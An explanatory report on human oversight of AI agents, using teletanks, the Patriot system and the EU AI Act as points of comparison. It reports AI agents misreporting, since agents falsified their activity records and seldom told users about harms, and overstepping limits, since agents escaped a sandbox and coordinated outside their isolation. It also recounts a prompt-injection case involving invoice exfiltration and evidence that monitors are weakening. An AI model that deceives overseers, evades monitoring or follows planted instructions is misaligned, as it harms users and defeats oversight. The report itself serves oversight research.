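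People also need to know when to check on an agent if they are to interrupt it. In interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control of the agent's screen. Checking every step seemed pointless to them because they could have done the job themselves. They wanted checkpoints along the way instead of one check at the end.

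Regular checks can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes. If an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each of 40 steps, it has a 55% chance of making at least one by the end (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A mistake at step 5 could spoil the next 35 steps. If a person checked the work every ten steps and noticed the mistake, it would spoil at most five more.

Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

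In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures are rough estimates because another Anthropic model classified the actions, often without seeing the wider system around the agent.

### What the overseer cannot see

An approval prompt shows the next action, but the harm may come from how earlier actions led to it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so even an attentive user might say yes.

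With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of such unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, they approved 32.5%. When it combined the relevant events into one statement of the consequence, they approved 24.2%, though the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 86% instead of 92%.

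An overseer may depend on the agent to report a problem, and the agent may not report it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks that were harmful only because of a fact displayed on a page along the way. In one set of runs with DeepSeek models, the page always loaded before the decision, but between 39% and 87% of runs ended in the harmful step, depending on where the fact appeared. Agents took the harmful step and told the user about the problem in fewer than 2% of runs, so anyone reading only the final message would have had little reason to suspect harm.

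Agents can also do things that nobody has thought to watch for. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how the agents used these exchanges to coordinate large projects outside their assigned tasks. METR also found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own activity records, which later review relies on.

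No one person could have followed 1,200 agents, whatever their fan-out. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though these agents were often unreliable. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so we can't tell from it which one should have caught the messages.

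Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor agents because agents produce more than people can read. A monitor reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

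*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, describes a simulation in which the monitor checked only actions and the sandbox was the weakest of those tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Monitors caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

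Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems of up to about six minutes this way. When a model can do more without writing, a monitor has less of its reasoning to read. In another test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation, which makes it harder to tell whether it would behave the same way in ordinary use.

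AISI still relies on monitoring. After agents in one of its security tests went beyond their task and acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute then added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

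- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

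None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for systems built into products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, though one that tidies a programmer's folders normally would not. The provider of the ranking agent could supply a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and the overseer might still approve almost everything.

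### Can a rule make oversight work?

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a broader version of this criticism in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that required such oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. The research suggested that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they often fail to recognise an algorithm's bad advice and sometimes override its good advice.

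Green argues that the policies are worse than ineffective. They make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms by creating the expectation that a person will catch mistakes. They also let agencies and software companies shift the blame for a bad outcome onto the employee who approved it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether the agency may use the algorithm.

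Defenders of oversight accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. In "Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence" (2023), Johann Laux agrees that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that the AI Act gives little guidance on making them effective. Laux proposes institutions that do not simply trust the overseer, for example by requiring reasons for decisions, having several people decide together and holding overseers accountable.

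Sterz, Baum and colleagues reply in "On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" (2024) that oversight can work when the overseer has enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. A programmer who sees only a delete command has the power to stop it but doesn't know that prices.csv is still in use. On this view, the remedy is to improve the prompt the programmer sees or move the decision, rather than give up on human oversight.

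Another defence of human oversight applies even if it catches no errors. A person who is refused a loan may want somebody to hear their objection and take responsibility for the answer, even if the algorithm is more accurate. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Green's objection still applies, because an employee who approves every recommendation gives only the appearance of a hearing.

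The studies of AI agents support Green's view of ordinary approval prompts, which failed to stop most dangerous actions in two of the three experiments. They also give the defenders some support, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when the prompt explained the consequences. Both sides could accept Green's demand for evidence before deployment. That evidence could look much like Anthropic's planted-command test, though a regulator would have good reason to want someone other than the seller to run it.

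## Which lessons from the remote-controlled tanks apply to AI agents?

The lessons that apply best are narrow engineering ones, such as what a machine should do when its operator stops sending commands. The broader lesson, that an army gave up a machine because it was so hard to control from a distance, applies poorly because an AI agent can keep working without its operator and a teletank could not. The Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, is a closer match because people had to catch the machine's mistakes.

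### How to judge a precedent

A past case is a useful guide to a new one if the causes of its outcome are present in both, not just if the two look alike. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, which reminded American officials of the 1918 pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, then stopped when some of them developed a paralysing illness. No pandemic came. The virus seemed related to the 1918 virus, but a pandemic needs a virus that spreads easily, and this one hardly spread beyond the base.

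Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard scholars, examined that decision in *Thinking in Time* (1986) and proposed a routine for avoiding such mistakes. As War on the Rocks describes it, decision-makers list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. They also write down the similarities and differences in any suggested historical comparison before drawing a conclusion from it.

Cost and vulnerability do not adequately explain why either the teletank or the Black Prince failed, although they are the reasons usually given. A lesson for AI agents based on the tanks' cost would therefore rest on something that was not the main cause of their failure.

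Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) shows how hard it can be to persuade people to give up a bad comparison. Khong studied the American decisions in 1965 to escalate the Vietnam War and found that officials tended to choose past cases for their surface resemblance, then held on to them when colleagues pointed out differences. George Ball, a senior State Department official, listed ways Vietnam differed from Korea but lost the argument.

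Historical comparisons also attract people who have already made up their minds. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* makes this point and cites a study in which an appeal to history shifted support for a foreign policy by about 7 percent. People could use the teletank in this way, either as proof that human oversight is hopeless or as a model for having a person command every action.

Matthijs Maas argues in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. If the purpose is to predict what happens to human oversight, the relevant features are who makes the decisions and what happens without the overseer, not that a tank has tracks and an AI agent is software.

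### Relatives of the teletank

Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including robots and weapons, but no remote-controlled vehicle. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between teletanks and the oversight of AI agents, so the comparison here is a new test of the analogy.

Writers have linked the tanks to other machines. Roblin's *In the 1930s Nations were Experimenting with Radio-Controlled Tanks* likens them to modern drone warfare. According to www1.ru's *The Mystery of TT-26* (2026), the developers of the Kuryer, a Russian ground robot, call the teletank the direct ancestor of today's robotic platforms. Popular Science had earlier called the teletank "a precursor with no real descendants". Viktor Shcherbitsky, a former teletank soldier, said in an interview in *The Teletank* that the lunar rover was the most genuine teletank. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) does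 not mention the tanks and dates the first teleoperation systems to nuclear research in the 1940s.

These are all claims about ancestry, and ancestry is weak evidence about oversight. The Kuryer could descend from the teletank and still have different problems, because its operator may have a camera. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) is more relevant. It gives a short history of human control, from machines that people commanded directly through valves and switches to autonomous systems that act too fast for anyone to supervise directly. A teletank belongs near the beginning of that history and an AI agent at the end, which is a reason for caution in applying lessons from one to the other.

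### Seven features compared

| Feature | Teletank | AI agent | Same cause at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who originates actions | The operator, for every movement | The model, once a person has set a goal | No |
| What the overseer sees | The tank from behind, with nothing sent back | The next action and, on request, a long record | Partly |
| How much a command can express | One of about sixteen functions | Anything a sentence can, or just yes or no | No |
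| What happens when contact is lost | The tank stops after 30 seconds | The agent carries on, unless it is waiting for approval | No |
| What attention costs | One operator for each tank, almost all the time | Seconds for each approval, possibly hundreds of times a day | Partly |
| Who attacks the link | A jammer could, but power lines caused the known trouble | Anyone who can place text where the agent will read it | Partly |
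| Whether a person can take over | Yes, a driver could climb in | Usually, if the person still understands the work | Yes |

The first row has the largest consequences. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that when people give an agent a goal, they also give it room to decide how to pursue it. If the agent's actions drift from what the user wanted, it may alter data or delete files. A teletank operator could press the wrong button or misjudge a ditch, but never had to check whether the tank had misunderstood the mission, because the operator made all the decisions.

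A teletank operator could supply far more information than a programmer may give an AI agent. At 2 bits a second, the operator could send 2,400 bits in 20 minutes of driving. If a programmer types "Delete the old test data but keep any file the reports use", the instruction is about 60 characters long. English carries roughly one bit per character by Claude Shannon's estimate, so the instruction contains about 60 bits.

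Approvals add very little to this. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and if people say yes 97% of the time, the average is

−0.97 × log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 × log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19 bits

Twenty approvals therefore add about 4 bits, for a total of 64. The model must infer everything else, including which reports the programmer meant. A rare "no" can still matter a lot, because it can save a folder. But the model makes most of the decisions in those 20 minutes, whereas a teletank's operator made all of them.

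Teletank operators and programmers supervising AI agents both seem to have trouble seeing what their machines are doing, but the operators had too little information and the programmers often have too much. If an agent takes 40 steps and each produces 500 words of commands and results, the programmer has 20,000 words to read, which takes well over an hour. A television camera might have solved the teletank operator's problem, but more information would make the programmer's worse. The programmer needs somebody or something to pick out the events that matter, as the more effective approval prompts did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

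The tanks are more instructive about false commands. In 1937 the British radio tank Edward drove around by itself because its receiver picked up stray radiation as commands. An AI agent can go wrong in a similar way when it reads a web page or a supplier's note that contains hidden instructions. The user's request and the material the agent reads both reach the model as text, so the agent, like the tank, can't reliably tell a command from something that resembles one.

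The radio remedy only partly works for AI agents. Error checks in digital radios work because noise hardly ever forms a valid message, but a hidden instruction is valid text. A digital signature could prove which messages came from the user, but the agent would still have to read unsigned pages to do its job, and their contents could influence it. It is therefore safer to limit what the agent may do after reading them than to rely on it to spot every trick.

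The Soviet arrangement applies best to the problem of taking over from an agent. Crews drove the teletanks to the edge of the battle by hand, so they kept the skill they needed when the army removed the radio equipment in 1941, although nobody had planned this as training. A programmer who hands every task to an agent gets no such practice. Doing part of the ordinary work by hand would preserve the skill.

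### The best case for the precedent

The strongest argument for the precedent is that people drop oversight when it is burdensome, slow or poorly informed, even if their organisation has officially adopted it. The Red Army formally adopted the teletank, yet one of its two teletank battalions seems never to have used radio control in battle. Anthropic built permission checks into its coding agent, but a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

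A simple calculation shows why people might do this without being lazy. Checking an action is worth the time only if

time per check < chance of harm × share of harmful actions the person stops × time lost to each one

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and each check takes 16 seconds. If the person stops 14% of the harmful actions, as in Anthropic's test, checking is worthwhile only if the average harmful action would do more damage than losing about 32 hours of work. If the person could stop 89%, the share that automated screening blocked, the threshold would fall to 5 hours. Even someone who takes the danger seriously therefore has a reason to drop oversight that works poorly.

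The calculation ignores who bears the loss. A programmer who skips the check saves 16 seconds, but a colleague may lose the file. Counting only the programmer's time makes oversight look less worthwhile than it is, so an employer may reasonably require checks that employees would choose to skip.

Teletanks offer only modest support for this argument. Their crews also faced rough ground and equipment that often failed, so we can't tell how much the effort of remote control mattered by itself. The studies of approval prompts are better evidence because they are based on direct observation of people using agents. The tanks would add to that evidence only if we could use them to predict something those studies can't show, such as what people do after they give up on oversight.

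### The opposite direction

The teletank is a misleading precedent for what happens when people give up step-by-step control of AI agents. When the Red Army gave up radio control, it put drivers back inside the tanks, where they could see the ground and feel the tank swing, so people had closer control of the machines than before. When a programmer switches off approval prompts, the agent works with less human control. If agents followed the teletank's path, people who were tired of prompts would go back to writing the code themselves. Some may do so, but according to Anthropic's figures, experienced users let the agent run without manual approval more often than beginners do.

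A teletank operator who stopped paying attention gained nothing, because the tank soon hit an obstacle or came to a halt. A programmer who stops paying attention to an AI agent saves time immediately, because the agent keeps producing work. Teletanks therefore created pressure to find a better way for a person to drive them, while agents create pressure to manage without the person.

There was also no alternative to a human driver in 1941. Ukraine's ground robots show how the outcome changes when there is one. They share the teletank's basic problem, a link that can fail, but jamming and the demands on operators' attention are now reasons to let them steer themselves. A more defensible lesson is that people replace burdensome remote control with whatever can do the job without it. For a T-26 that was a driver inside the tank, and for an AI agent it may be automated screening or no check at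 all.

This claim is weaker than the original one and depends on knowing the alternatives, but it has a practical use. A company that makes approvals more burdensome should ask what its staff will do instead, since they are unlikely to do everything by hand.

### Should an agent stop when nobody answers?

The teletank's rule of halting 30 seconds after losing its link is more promising for AI agents. An agent could also halt if its overseer went silent, but its designers would first have to decide what counts as silence.

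A teletank on the move needed frequent commands, so half a minute without contact meant that something was wrong. An AI agent may receive nothing from its user for 20 minutes while everything goes well, so its designers would need a regular signal. The user's computer could send one every few seconds, but this would show only that the connection worked, not that anyone was watching. A button that the user had to press every ten minutes would be slightly better evidence that someone was. Many trains have a similar device to check that the driver is alert. But pressing the button can become a habit, just as approving prompts can.

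Stopping an AI agent is safe if the agent can pause between two actions without leaving anything broken and if nothing else is waiting for it to finish. An agent stopped halfway through a task may meet neither condition.

| What the agent is doing when contact fails | What an immediate halt leaves behind | A better default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files or editing a private copy | Unfinished work but no damage | Halt at once |
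| Moving £500 between two accounts | £500 missing from one account and not yet in the other | Complete or reverse the transfer, then halt |
| Converting a shop's live database to a new format | A mixture that neither the old program nor the new one can read | Restore the saved version, then halt |
| Replacing servers one at a time | One server out of service | Bring that server back, then halt |
| Sending 1,000 emails that quote a wrong price | Some wrong emails sent and the rest held back | Halt at once |

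Database software can protect the bank transfer by grouping its changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the agent stops after taking the £500 out but before putting it in the other account, the database cancels the withdrawal. No such mechanism can recall an email, so the agent should have approval before it starts sending.

The order of the steps can also make a halt safe. Suppose an agent must move the 1,000 files in the old-data folder to an archive. If it copies every file, checks the copies and only then deletes the originals, a halt at any point leaves at least one complete set. If it moves the files one by one, a halt may leave 400 in one place and 600 in the other. No files are lost, but a program that needs all of them in one place may fail.

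The length of the delay also needs rethinking. An agent that acts every three seconds would take ten actions in half a minute, and any one of them could delete the folder. Waiting ten minutes might be harmless if the agent only read files. Limits on types of action would therefore work better than a single timer. An agent that lost contact with its operator could keep reading and finish steps that a person had already approved, but could not start a new deletion, payment or message. The US directive on autonomous weapons sets a similar limit for semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications.

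What a machine has started can continue after the machine stops. If the Soviet demolition tank followed the ordinary stop rule and lost contact just after dropping its charge, as it began to reverse at walking pace, it would have halted about 40 metres from the charge with the fuse running. The crew of the control tank would have had to regain contact before the explosion. Similarly, an AI agent can schedule a deletion for midnight or start other agents before it is stopped, so a stop rule has to cover those jobs as well.

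Ordinary software outside the model should enforce the stop, as it should enforce permission rules, because an agent might not follow an instruction to halt. The teletank's timer was a separate mechanism that needed no decision from anyone.

Even a well-designed stop has a weakness that the teletank's designers would have recognised, which is that anyone who can break the link can stop the machine. If a company's agents halt whenever the approval service goes down, an attacker who disables that service can halt them all. This is a nuisance if the agents tidy files, but if they defend the company's network, halting them may be the attacker's goal. Defensive agents therefore need a small set of actions that they may continue without approval, chosen in advance by people who have time to think about them.

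### A closer match: the Patriot

The Stanford political scientist Alexander George warns that it is dangerous to draw a lesson from a single historical case, so it makes sense to compare the teletank with a rival precedent, the Patriot missile system. The Patriot combines a radar, computers and missile launchers to defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computers classify an object and work out whether to engage it, so the Patriot, unlike a teletank, makes decisions for people to oversee.

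The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) calls these management by consent and management by exception. The first corresponds closely to having a human in the loop and to an agent with approval prompts, and the second to having a human on the loop and to an agent without approval prompts.

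John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. His paper *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything would have been a target during a nuclear war. The Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the mode seemed to work well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the risks of relying on it, but could not persuade the army to be cautious.

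In March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The classification criteria were too broad, and the aircraft's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded signal from the ground, had a fault the crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

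The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired and killed both men in the Tornado. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that believed a missile was coming towards it had good reason to think waiting was dangerous.

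After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was ready, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

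The officer's order had an unintended effect because of a setting the officer had forgotten or didn't know about. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI agent. A programmer who switched off approval prompts yesterday might ask the agent today to "get the new version ready", expecting it to stop before publishing. With the prompts off, the agent could publish the new version without asking. An agent's settings should therefore be visible when they matter.

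An army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do. The case is a good example of Ben Green's complaint that human oversight of algorithms can shift blame onto the person nearest the machine.

### Rare mistakes among thousands of flights

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft engaged by mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted three friendly-fire incidents because it included an American aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery. It still judged the missile defence a substantial success.

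Its explanation is partly arithmetic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of only about 1 in 20,000, but real targets were so rare that almost one engagement in five was wrong.

Screening an AI agent raises a similar difficulty. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and a screening model catches nine of them but also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions. That adds about 40 false alarms, so about four in five alarms are false, and a person who reviews them may learn to approve the blocked actions without checking. Making the screening more accurate on harmless actions would help more than asking the reviewer to concentrate harder.

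The Patriot's operators, by contrast, trusted alarms they should have questioned, but long uneventful periods made both kinds of checking hard. The American general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports the same problem in businesses, where people who supervise large numbers of automated processes that are rarely wrong become exhausted and their attention wanders.

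### How the Patriot's overseers lost control, and got it back

Unlike the teletank, the Patriot also changed in the same direction as AI agents, toward less direct human control. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes how its operators moved "by degrees" from manual control to supervising an automated system, as designers added features to cope with new threats. The army did not change its training or staffing to match. A programmer makes a similar shift by first letting an AI agent edit files, then run any command in one folder, and finally do anything.

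Afterwards, the Air Force, which had authority over the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was human control in the strictest sense, but Hawley writes that it "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm. A company that responds to an accident by requiring approval for every agent action could make the agent equally useless, and then face pressure to lift the rule.

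The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved, with new software, displays and training to support them. Hawley was more sceptical of people's ability to supervise, and wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. But Hawley did not want to abolish automation, which may be the only defence against many missiles at once. Hawley's remedy was to teach crews when the system fails, using hard cases they had not seen before. Planting an occasional harmful request among an AI agent's approval prompts would give programmers the same kind of practice, as long as approving it did no damage.

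People already treat the Patriot as a precedent for AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, lists both shootings and includes The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) among its reports on them. After three American F-15s came down over Kuwait in March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) brought up the Tornado. Suspicion fell on a Kuwaiti Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter jet, but the cause was still unsettled when the article appeared, so the incident can't yet support a lesson about either.

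The comparison has limits. Most agents can wait an hour for an answer without anyone dying, so requiring consent is far less dangerous than it was in Kuwait. Agents also allow finer control. Hawley complains that operators had few points at which they could influence the Patriot's automatic mode, whereas a programmer can let an agent read freely and still require approval for deletions. But an agent's dangerous step can be harder to recognize, since it may be a routine command to delete a folder called old-data, while the Patriot's crews always knew that theirs was firing a missile.
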